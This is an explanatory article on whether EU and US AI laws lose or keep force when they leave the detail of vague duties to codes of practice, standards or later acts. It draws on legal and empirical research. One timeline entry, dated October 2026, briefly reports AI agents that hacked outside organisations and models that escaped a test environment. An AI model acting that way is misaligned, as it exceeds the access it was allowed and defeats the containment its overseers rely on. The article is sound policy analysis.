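# Vague duties and deferred detail in AI law: whether codes of practice weaken the rules or restore them

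## How a law can keep its clauses and lose force

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) state a company's duties in general words and leave the detail to another document or a later decision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a prominent example, obliges the developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce serious risks, but a separate, voluntary document describes how to do so. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published this document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), on 10 July 2025. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the Code key to the Act's implementation. Some observers hold that a duty loses its force once its content moves to another document, while others hold that the later document can restore that force or even add to it.

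### Precise duties and open-ended duties

Lawmakers decide in advance what a precise duty requires, so anyone can check whether a firm met it. An open-ended duty is worded only in general terms, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and a court or regulator decides case by case what it requires. Lawyers call these "rules" and "standards", but "precise" and "open-ended" duties are less confusing names here because a "standard" in AI law is usually a technical specification.

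*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses driving to illustrate the difference between a precise duty, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, and an open-ended one, such as a ban on reckless driving. A legislature that sets a speed limit decides beforehand which conduct is unacceptable, whereas a ban on recklessness leaves a court to decide afterwards, on the facts of one case. The court can weigh circumstances that no drafter foresaw, but drivers know less about which conduct is unlawful. The best-known open-ended duty is reasonable care, which comes from negligence law and requires a person to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances.

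Clauses often mix exact and vague terms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The forbidden result is fairly exact. But the ban covers systems with another purpose only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not built in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

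An open-ended duty can be stronger than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 40. An instruction to drive slowly would slow them down, but a limit of 55 would not. Abbott and colleagues add that general wording usually lets people interpret a duty in their own interest, unless someone else has the authority to interpret it.

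Dilution means that a new version of a law requires less, or can compel less, than the previous one. Deferral means leaving the content of a duty to a later document or decision. Lawmakers can dilute a duty without deferring anything, as the Digital Omnibus shows. Article 4 of the AI Act used to oblige firms that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. Since July 2026 it has obliged them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The article kept its number, its subject and the firms it addresses, but it now requires less. Lawmakers can also defer without diluting, for example by leaving a safety limit to a regulator who then sets a stricter limit than the legislature would have passed.

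### Three dimensions of a legal duty

Abbott and colleagues wrote about treaties and international bodies, but they took national statutes as their model of hard law. They describe any legal commitment along three dimensions. Obligation is how legally binding the commitment is. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret and apply it, and perhaps to make further rules. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three because it is binding, it sets a numerical limit, and courts and an agency have authority to interpret and apply it.

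Each dimension can change independently of the others. For example, a few soft words can weaken obligation even in a formally binding text. The UN climate convention requires its parties to limit emissions, but only after they consider their own national priorities and circumstances. The International Monetary Fund's articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

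A law can be high in obligation and delegation but low in precision. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community named some forbidden agreements between firms, such as price-fixing. Because its drafters could not foresee every harmful agreement, they added a general ban on agreements that distort competition. European courts and regulators then built a large body of law on that general ban. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has binding, detailed rules, but its parties gave no outside body much authority to implement them. Abbott and colleagues rank the competition rules above the ozone rules because they give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision, though they warn readers not to treat the ranking as a strict scale.

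That ranking gives some comfort to defenders of open-ended duties, but only if somebody independent fills in the detail. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts and agencies are weak, the actors governed by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. The word "adequate" can therefore have very different force in two laws, depending on whether a regulator or the regulated firm decides what it means. A developer that sets its own safety threshold is not a third party, so leaving the threshold to that developer lowers precision without adding delegation in this sense.

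Precision and delegation can also trade off. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precise wording, a sign of hard law, may also indicate that little authority has been delegated. For example, at the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to avoid giving the court broad power.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave stringency, or how much a duty requires, out of the three dimensions. A binding, exact and well-policed limit can still be so generous that no firm comes near it. The dimensions also exclude compliance, so a high score on all three does not show that anyone obeys the law.

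### One clause, written five ways

Suppose a law contains this clause: "Test every model for capability X before release, and do not release a model that scores above Y." Capability X might be skill at helping a novice make a biological weapon. The legislature has written the content of the duty itself, and the duty binds every developer. To prove a breach, a regulator needs to show only that a developer released a model without testing it or released one that scored above Y. A developer could still choose an easy test, so a fully precise clause would also name the test.

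Lawmakers could instead require developers to "take reasonable care that no released model has a dangerous level of capability X". Nobody specifies in advance what reasonable care involves. Each developer decides first, and a court may later replace that judgement with its own. To win a dispute, a regulator must establish what a careful developer would have done and show that this one did less. The duty is binding but sets no binding number, so a score above Y is now only evidence, which the developer can answer with its own experts. Abbott and colleagues note that national legal systems can use duties like this because they have established courts, whose decisions gradually make the duty more exact. In the first cases, however, there are no earlier decisions to draw on.

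A code of practice describes ways to meet a legal duty, and firms may usually choose not to follow it. A clause that relies on a code might read: "Assess and reduce the risks from capability X before release. You may follow the code of practice to show that you have done so." The code's drafters then choose the test and the score. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Only the general duty binds every firm. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that companies that decline to sign remain under the Act's obligations but may report their compliance differently. If a firm follows the code, a regulator can compare its conduct with the code's text. If a firm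 declines, the regulator has to argue from the general duty, and a score above the code's limit does not by itself prove a breach.

Lawmakers could also rely on a technical standard: "Test for capability X by appropriate methods and keep it at an acceptable level. A firm that follows the harmonised standard counts as complying." Committees at a standards body write the standard, which is "harmonised" when the Commission has requested it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but it gives firms a presumption of conformity, which following a code does not. Under *Article 40*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities must presume that a firm that meets the standard also meets the duty, to the extent that the standard covers it. A regulator who thinks such a firm's model is unsafe has to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the firm did not meet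 the standard or that the standard leaves part of the duty uncovered. The presumption protects firms that meet the standard even if the committee chose a lax score.

The remaining device is an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power in an EU law. A clause that relies on one might read: "Test every model for capability X before release, and do not release a model that scores above the limit that the Commission sets by implementing act." Commission officials draft the limit and a committee of national representatives votes on it. No firm can breach the limit until it is set, but after that it binds everyone, and a regulator can prove a breach with the same few facts as under the original clause. An implementing act can also leave firms a choice of method. *Article 41*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the Commission issue "common specifications"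 by implementing act when standards fail to arrive, but a firm may depart from them if it can justify a solution that is at least equivalent.

All four rewritten clauses are binding on the day of the vote, but none of them contains Y. Their force then depends largely on the fallback, meaning whatever applies if nobody ever writes the detail or if a firm declines to follow it. The reasonable-care version applies without any further document. With a code or a technical standard, the fallback is the general duty, which is vague but in force. The implementing-act version is the strongest once the act is finished, but it has the weakest fallback, because the ban on release has no effect without a number.

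### The EU AI Act

Lawmakers added the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products, late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes the class begins at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) of training. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states the duties in open-ended terms, such as an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Code supplies the detail, and the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the providers. A company that signs the Code, or one of its chapters, is a signatory. For a model with systemic risk, the signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), which sets out how it assesses,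 accepts and reduces systemic risk. The signatory also defines risk tiers, measurable levels of model capability that it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the terms of the invented clause, the company proposes its own Y. It gives the AI Office a Model Report before placing the model on the market. A harmonised standard may later take over the Code's role, and under *Article 56*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may write common rules by implementing act if the Code proves inadequate.

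A separate set of duties covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Their providers must meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. For these duties, harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, with common specifications as the fallback. The standards ran late, and the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

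### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

The dates of the legislative steps from December 2022 to May 2024 come from europeansources.info, an index of EU documents.

- **April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **6 December 2022:** The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopts its position.
- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position.
- **9 December 2023:** Parliament and Council reach an informal deal.
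- **13 March 2024:** Parliament endorses the agreed text.
- **21 May 2024:** The Council endorses it too.
- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force, with duties that start in stages.
- **November 2024:** The experts release the first draft of the Code.
- **2 February 2025:** The Act's first prohibitions start to apply.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the final Code.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties for general-purpose models start to apply, on the date the European Commission had announced.
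- **16 June 2026:** Parliament adopts its position on the Digital Omnibus, as the Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026) records.
- **29 June 2026:** The Council gives the Digital Omnibus its final approval.
- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus enters into force, postponing the high-risk duties and ending the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act.
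- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
- **24 August 2026:** The AI Office sends model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
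- **14 October 2026:** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

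## The case that deferral weakens AI rules

Critics of deferral do not usually accuse lawmakers of setting out to weaken a duty. They argue that a duty tends to lose force when somebody else writes its content later, even if nobody votes to weaken it. Gardhouse and colleagues make a version of this argument about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. They warn that the discretion left to providers, together with industry's part in writing standards, could dilute the limits on such systems. The general argument has four premises:

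1. The detail is settled where regulated firms have more information, staff and access than anyone else.
2. The public and parliament pay less attention once a law has passed.
3. Firms answer a vague duty with procedures of their own design, and regulators and courts come to accept those procedures as compliance.
4. Missing detail becomes a reason to postpone the duty.

All four claims are empirical, and the history of the EU's Code bears on each, although enforcement is so recent that the third has barely been tested. Many critics also object in principle that private bodies and appointed experts have no mandate to decide questions of rights, and evidence about how strict the Code turned out to be could not settle that objection.

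### Who settles the detail

JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for the AI Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most of its members come from industry. Academics and civil-society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack the resources or do not know that they can. The Act also gives model providers the leading role in drawing up a code of practice and other groups a supporting role. Near the end of the Code's drafting, critics complained that several large American providers had enjoyed privileged access and too much influence over the final text. The evidence cited for that complaint is thin, since Gardhouse and colleagues rely on an opinion piece that one of them, Amin Oueslati, co-wrote.

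Firms' influence matters most where the finished documents leave a choice open. For example, the standard provides metrics and methods for measuring an AI agent's accuracy, but no minimum score the agent must reach before it goes on sale. Under the Code, providers likewise choose the evaluations and safeguards they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and justify their choice. The Code lists possible safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but does not require any of these. These gaps do not prove that firms lobbied for them, because experts who did not know the right threshold would also have left it open.

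Providers are also the first to decide whether a duty applies to them. The AppliedAI Initiative examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively place nearly 40 percent of them in one of the Act's risk categories. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains staff on the job falls under the Act's wording on educational and vocational institutions. But that ambiguity is in the statute, so it counts against vague drafting more than against deferral.

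Defenders of deferral can reply that firms have the same advantages in a legislature. Developers know most about their models whoever writes the rule, and a parliament that had fixed a test and a threshold in 2023 would have needed the same companies' advice. The Code at least had independent experts in charge and a formal way for outsiders to contribute. Critics therefore have to show that firms had more influence over the deferred text than they would have had over the statute. Nobody can rerun the legislative process, but readers can partly test the claim by checking whether changes between drafts of the Code followed industry's requests more often than other people's.

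### Attention after the vote

The second premise rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. When parliament votes on a bill, journalists have an event to cover and members have a record to defend. Neither is true when a committee works on test methods. Firms with a great deal at stake can keep specialists on the subject for years, while campaigners with small budgets move on to the next bill. Firms can therefore negotiate the rules a second time during implementation, against fewer opponents.

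This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The low turnout of civil-society groups at JTC 21 fits the premise, but a shortage of money would explain it equally well. The Code looks like a counterexample because many outsiders contributed to it after the Act had passed, but their number is weak evidence of public attention or of how much time each of them could spend. Parliament's return to the Act in 2026 shows that political attention can revive, but lawmakers then postponed duties, so renewed attention does not always favour stricter rules.

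A researcher could test the premise on the Code by comparing press coverage, parliamentary questions and submissions from each type of participant before and after the Act's adoption. To confirm the critics' view, the researcher would need to find both that attention fell and that the text weakened where outside scrutiny was lowest.

### When a firm's own procedures count as compliance

The best evidence for the third premise comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination". In a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Edelman studied how employers dealt with that gap. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast page on her work, lists three features of a law that leave organisations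 to work out compliance for themselves: ambiguous terms, constraints on the organisations' procedures, and weak enforcement. Employers responded by creating new offices and posts. Other employers were likely to copy a response if it survived legal challenge or never faced one.

In a 1999 article, Edelman and two co-authors traced one such response, the internal grievance procedure. Employers came to believe that having a procedure would protect them from liability, whether or not it reduced discrimination. Some courts then treated the procedure as evidence of sufficient effort, while others still held the employer liable. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations a law governs end up supplying its meaning. Edelman (2016) set out the full theory in the book *Working Law*.

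*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study who won. The researchers listed district and appeals court opinions from the legal database Westlaw in date order and took every fiftieth case. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then coded how judges treated 45 kinds of workplace structure, such as anti-discrimination policies and staged disciplinary systems. They coded a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated it as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not.

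Krieger and colleagues describe an example of deference, *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer pointed to its complaints policy, which told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, in her case the alleged harasser, and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do", which turned the open-ended word "reasonable" into a test that almost any written policy could pass.

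Deference grew over time. It appeared in 20 to 30 percent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. Edelman and colleagues found none in appeals court opinions before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 percent. They found it most likely when the employee lacked clout and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent.

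Employees won at least a partial victory in 43 percent of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues estimated how deference changed those chances, controlling for the type of court, the claims, the year and several facts about the employee. Their figures imply that each structure a judge deferred to without examining it cut the odds of an employee's victory by about two-thirds, almost as much as the cut of about 70 percent for a structure the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

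These figures do not prove that deference caused employers to win, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might cite its policies to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions cannot rule this out, but they give reasons to doubt that it explains the whole pattern. The link between deference and employer wins held when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in 450 rulings at a stage where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee.

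The evidence is more seriously limited for the argument about AI because the coders recorded whether a judge had examined a policy, not whether it worked. The two studies show courts accepting untested procedures, but they do not measure how much discrimination followed. Krieger and colleagues cite other research that fills part of the gap. It found that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, whereas agreements that held employers accountable for hiring or promotion goals increased their numbers among managers.

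Under the Code, a signatory writes its own Framework and Model Report, and the AI Office could similarly end up checking only that both documents exist and are complete, without asking whether the tests in them would detect a dangerous model. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a safeguard is "appropriate", and American judges deferred most on this kind of question.

But American employers devised their structures themselves, and none of the discrimination statutes explicitly required them, whereas independent experts decided what a Framework must cover. A specialist regulator also reads the companies' documents, while American judges saw an employer's policies only when somebody sued. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2017) compared government compliance reviews with lawsuits in the United States. The reviews appeared better at producing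 lasting change inside organisations, although their effect depended on the regulatory environment. If that result carries over to AI, firms can write their own procedures without weakening the duty, provided that a regulator examines them closely and has political support for doing so.

The critics' case will be stronger if the AI Office accepts Frameworks without questioning the risk tiers in them, and weaker if it makes a company tighten a tier that is too lax. There is little evidence yet, because the Office has only recently begun to request information from companies.

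### Missing detail as a reason for delay

When a duty has a compliance date but the document explaining it does not yet exist, firms can fairly ask for more time. Lawmakers find this hard to refuse, because it looks unjust to punish firms for failing to guess what a rule requires. The duty then takes effect months or years late, even if its wording never changes. Gardhouse and colleagues call the slow work on standards a key factor in the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The arrangement also creates an awkward incentive, because firms that would rather comply later have members on the committee whose delays postpone the duty. This incentive matters even if no one stalled on purpose.

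However, the EU could postpone the duties only by passing a new law, so elected politicians made the decision in public and could have refused. They could also have let the duties start on time and relied on the duties' general wording. Something similar happened with general-purpose models, where the duties began on schedule even though the Code had appeared only about three weeks earlier. This evidence suggests that late detail makes postponement more likely but not inevitable.

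### Rights without a mandate

The legitimacy objection to deferral predates the Act. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, yet lawmakers modelled much of it on product-safety law, in which industry committees have long written the technical detail. Engineers can agree on how to test a lift cable without making a political decision. But with software that sorts job applications, somebody has to decide how large a gap between the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women is tolerable, and that is a question about equality. A committee answers part of it by choosing the metric, and if the committee sets no threshold, the provider answers the rest. Voters cannot remove the committee,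 the provider or the experts who wrote the Code.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU AI Act, against requirements drawn from political theory. One requirement, legitimacy, is that people bound by a decision can understand and assess the reasons for it. Another, non-domination, is that people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. Across the six cases, these two requirements were strained more consistently than the ability to correct or shut down a system. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

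Supporters of deferral answer that the bodies writing standards and codes have an indirect mandate, because elected lawmakers chose to rely on them. They add that the Commission controls which standards gain legal effect and that firms remain free to comply in another way. Rost's definition partly supports their argument, because it concerns the reasons for a decision rather than who made it. A committee could therefore meet the definition by explaining its threshold in plain terms, and even a parliament could fail to meet it if it picked a number without explanation.

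However, the provider is free to comply in another way, while the rejected job applicant has no such choice. The two sides disagree about whether a vote to delegate is enough, or whether the people who make the value judgement must themselves answer to the public. Someone could believe that the experts had no right to decide, even if they wrote a stricter Code than Parliament would have.

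## The case that deferral keeps rules strong, and the view that it depends

Defenders of deferral argue that critics wrongly compare vague clauses with strict, accurate ones, which are rarely the alternative. More often, they say, the alternative is a precise clause that soon goes out of date or never passes. They draw partly on economics and partly on research into how companies respond to vague laws.

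### When it pays to write the detail first

The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked when lawmakers should settle the content of a duty before people act and when they should leave it to a court afterwards. A precise duty costs more to write because somebody has to study the problem first. An open-ended duty costs more to use because each firm has to work out what it requires, and a court has to work it out again if there is a dispute. Lawmakers pay once to write a duty, but the costs of using it recur. Precise duties are therefore cheaper overall for situations that come up often, and open-ended duties for situations that are rare or vary widely.

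*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of hazardous waste. Many small dry cleaners dispose of similar fluids, and few could study the effects themselves, so a regulator should specify the permitted methods in advance. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, studying the effects and specifying methods in advance may be wasted effort, because the situation may never arise.

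Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off for a duty to test AI models before release. Suppose one release in ten leads to a dispute, which costs €50,000 under a precise duty and €250,000 under an open-ended one. Disputes then cost an average of €5,000 per release under the precise duty and €25,000 under the open-ended one.

| | Precise duty | Open-ended duty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the duty | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
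| Developer's work per release | €20,000 | €120,000 |
| Average dispute cost per release | €5,000 | €25,000 |
| Total for 5 releases | €2,125,000 | €925,000 |
| Total for 15 releases | €2,375,000 | €2,375,000 |
| Total for 100 releases | €4,500,000 | €14,700,000 |

The precise duty costs €1.8 million more to write but saves €120,000 per release, so it breaks even at 15 releases. With 30 releases over three years, the precise duty costs €2.75 million and the open-ended one €4.55 million. But if technical progress forces the regulator to rewrite the precise duty from scratch every year, its cost rises to €6.75 million and the open-ended duty is cheaper.

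These totals leave out the effect on conduct, which favours precise duties. Kaplow argues that firms are more likely to follow a duty when they can learn its content cheaply. Under a vague duty, some firms avoid harmless activities for fear of liability, while others carry out harmful ones because they misjudge the risk.

This reasoning favours open-ended duties for the most capable AI models, because only a few companies build them and each new model may raise problems that the last one did not. Many more firms sell or use software that sorts job applications, and they face similar questions, so the same reasoning favours writing the detail early for them. Yet the EU deferred the detail for these high-risk systems too.

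Kaplow's analysis supports handing the detail of a duty to experts who write it promptly, but offers little support for leaving the duty vague for years. In this analysis, the important question is whether firms know what a duty requires before they act, whoever wrote the requirements. Kaplow points out that a vague ban on hazardous substances works almost like a list if everyone knows that a court will rely on a government study of such substances. A code of practice can have the same effect if developers expect the regulator to judge them by it. But Kaplow doubts the value of waiting for courts to supply the detail, because firms go without guidance in the meantime and courts often set a precedent with little more information than lawmakers had at the start. Lawmakers could commission a study instead, and they can revise a precise duty when they learn more.

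### The weaknesses of a fixed number

The AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 training operations, shows how a precise number can become outdated. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code, includes a July 2025 statement by the experts who led the chapter's drafting. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They wrote that the threshold may have suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models would cross it within a few years.

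The threshold stays fixed while developers use more computing power. If the largest training runs start at the threshold and quadruple in size each year, then after three years a model at the threshold would have used one sixty-fourth of the computing power of the largest model. The law would then cover many models far from the frontier, and a small regulator would have to divide its attention among them. The law could also miss a dangerous model if better training methods let a developer build it with less computing power than the threshold.

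The Act's open-ended wording has aged better. According to the drafting experts, its definition of systemic risk centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as models advance. The Code likewise requires signatories to keep their Frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", so the duty can become more demanding without an amendment. However, the signatories also do much of the work that defines the state of the art. If they all do poor testing, the duty may require little of any of them.

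The experts urged the Commission to update the threshold rather than abandon it. They also urged it to consider measures of capability, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. A precise duty can therefore keep up with technology if someone has the power and the will to revise it.

Precise numbers can also make rules easier to avoid. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, one percent below the threshold, and escape the presumption with almost the same model. Kaplow sees a similar problem in tax law, where detail fixed in advance can make evasion easier. Cautious firms may leave a margin when they cannot tell exactly where the limit is. Negligence research reviewed by Kaplow suggests that uncertainty can lead people to take more care than the law requires, because slightly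 more care may free them from all liability. Great uncertainty can instead lead them to take less care than the law requires.

The risk of avoidance is a stronger argument against precise numbers when they determine a law's scope than when they set safety limits. If a law bans the release of models that score above Y on a test of dangerous capability, a developer whose model scores just below Y has done what the legislature asked. The compute threshold helps decide which developers have duties at all, so a developer that stays just below it can avoid all of them.

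### What a coalition will pass

Defenders also argue that vagueness can help a duty win enough votes to pass. Suppose a parliament has 100 members. Forty will vote only for a strict limit on dangerous capability, 25 only for a lenient limit, and 35 oppose any duty. Neither limit can win a majority. A duty to keep the risk "acceptable" could win 65 votes, because supporters of both limits can hope to get the one they prefer later. If the only alternative is no duty, the vague clause has made the law stronger, even if the eventual limit is lenient.

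This argument assumes that a fixed limit would have failed in parliament, but no vote tested that. A bill's sponsors might give up a limit that would have passed, then describe the vague clause as the best they could get. The evidence from the AI Act is indirect. Chatham House reports that in early July 2025, more than a year after the Act's adoption, the heads of leading European companies called for a two-year pause in implementing the Act and the Code. This resistance makes it plausible that a fixed limit would have failed, but it also shows that the compromise did not end the dispute. If industry's complaint that the finished Code exceeds the Act has merit, supporters of strict duties can win some of the later arguments too.

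### Privacy officers and active regulators

Critics expect companies to answer a vague duty with empty procedures, as Edelman's research on American employers suggests they will. Research on privacy law points to the opposite conclusion. In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) compared how large companies in the United States, Germany, France and Spain protected personal data. They drew on internal documents and more than 60 interviews with regulators, with independent specialists, and with corporate privacy officers whom experts in the field had identified as leaders.

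American and German companies had stronger privacy practices. Their privacy officers held senior posts and took part in strategic decisions, and staff with privacy expertise worked in product development teams. Spanish companies mostly left privacy to central legal staff, and French companies gave it uneven attention. Companies in both countries concentrated on formal requirements such as registering databases.

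The pattern did not match how strict each country's law was on paper. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, policed privacy under a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. German law was more detailed, but companies still had to interpret it, and regulators mostly gave advice and could not issue binding regulations. French and Spanish companies had to follow detailed registration and data-use requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan suggest that the stronger practices arose "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity".

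In their explanation, a company needs only staff who can follow instructions if a regulator specifies every step. If the regulator instead expects the company to work out what privacy requires, and a bad answer could bring penalties or public criticism, the company needs an expert with enough authority to change a product. This explanation depends on outside pressure. American companies faced FTC enforcement, privacy campaigners and the threat of lawsuits. German companies had works councils, which represent employees, and data protection officers whose independence the law guaranteed. Without a strong civil society or a plausible risk of litigation, Bamberger and Mulligan would be "far more suspicious" of the idea that a company would act against its commercial interests.

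Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Britain for a 2015 book, which they discussed in an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove. They found that British companies lagged behind the American and German leaders. Yet their 2013 article cites research that groups Britain with Germany as a country that relied on self-regulation, so flexibility was evidently not enough to bring British companies level with the leaders.

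The interview also describes a change in Yahoo's conduct. In 2004 Yahoo disclosed the identity of the dissident journalist Shi Tao to the Chinese government, which led to Shi's imprisonment and a hearing in the US Congress. Several years later, Yahoo fought American intelligence demands for customer data in a secret court. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the law had not changed in the meantime, but the company had given its privacy staff more authority and resources. This is only one company, however, and public condemnation may have influenced its conduct as much as the new arrangements did.

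The wider study cannot show that ambiguity protected people's data. Bamberger and Mulligan say they did not design it to measure how well any company or country protects privacy. They add that results from recognised leaders do not generalise to ordinary companies. The officers also had reason to describe their own posts as important. A critic could say that a senior privacy officer is the kind of structure Edelman studied, which looks like compliance whether or not it works.

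The two bodies of research therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both studied offices and procedures more than the harm those were meant to prevent. The American courts in the employment studies often accepted a company's policy without examining it, while the privacy officers felt watched by people who might object. That difference could explain why similar ambiguity produced different responses, although neither body of research tested this directly. The French and Spanish interviews show that companies can also treat detailed rules as a box-ticking exercise, so vagueness alone cannot explain empty compliance.

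Germany's arrangement was also partly precise, in that the law required companies above a certain size to appoint a data protection officer but left the officer to interpret much of what privacy required. Similarly, Commitment 8 of the Code tells signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), but how to do so was still unclear enough in October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, to need a separate report. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist.

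### The conditional view

On the conditional view, whether deferral weakens or strengthens a duty depends on what happens after the vote and on the powers that lawmakers create beforehand. Bamberger and Mulligan's comparison supports this view, because corporate practices differed among countries with similar laws and were alike in countries with different ones. It also suggests that one source of pressure can partly replace another, as German works councils applied some of the pressure that came from campaigners in the United States.

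The danger is that "it depends" can explain any outcome after the fact. To be useful, the view has to name the conditions in advance and say what evidence would count. Four points are in dispute:

1. **Who writes the detail?** The changes between drafts of the Code can show whether regulated firms or independent experts prevailed.
2. **What is the fallback?** If a developer declines to sign the Code, the open question is whether a regulator could prove a breach from the Act's general wording alone.
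3. **Does anyone enforce the duty?** The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, although the two figures may not cover the same posts. The number of staff matters less than whether they challenge a company's own account of its risks.
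4. **Does anyone update the text?** The drafting experts proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Defenders need evidence that such revisions happen and that they keep pace with the models, since a revision can also loosen a duty.

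## Whether "reasonable care" asks less than a precise duty

Several American states have tried to regulate AI by requiring reasonable care, the simplest kind of open-ended duty. California's legislature changed the central phrase of one bill a few weeks before passing it, and Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care but repealed it before it took effect. Both cases help show how much a law loses by relying on this phrase.

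### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol that set out tests, safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down.

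The wording of the central duty softened twice. According to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, an early draft exempted a developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A later draft required "reasonable assurance" instead. By June 2024 the exemption was gone, and the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", according to the bill text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors.

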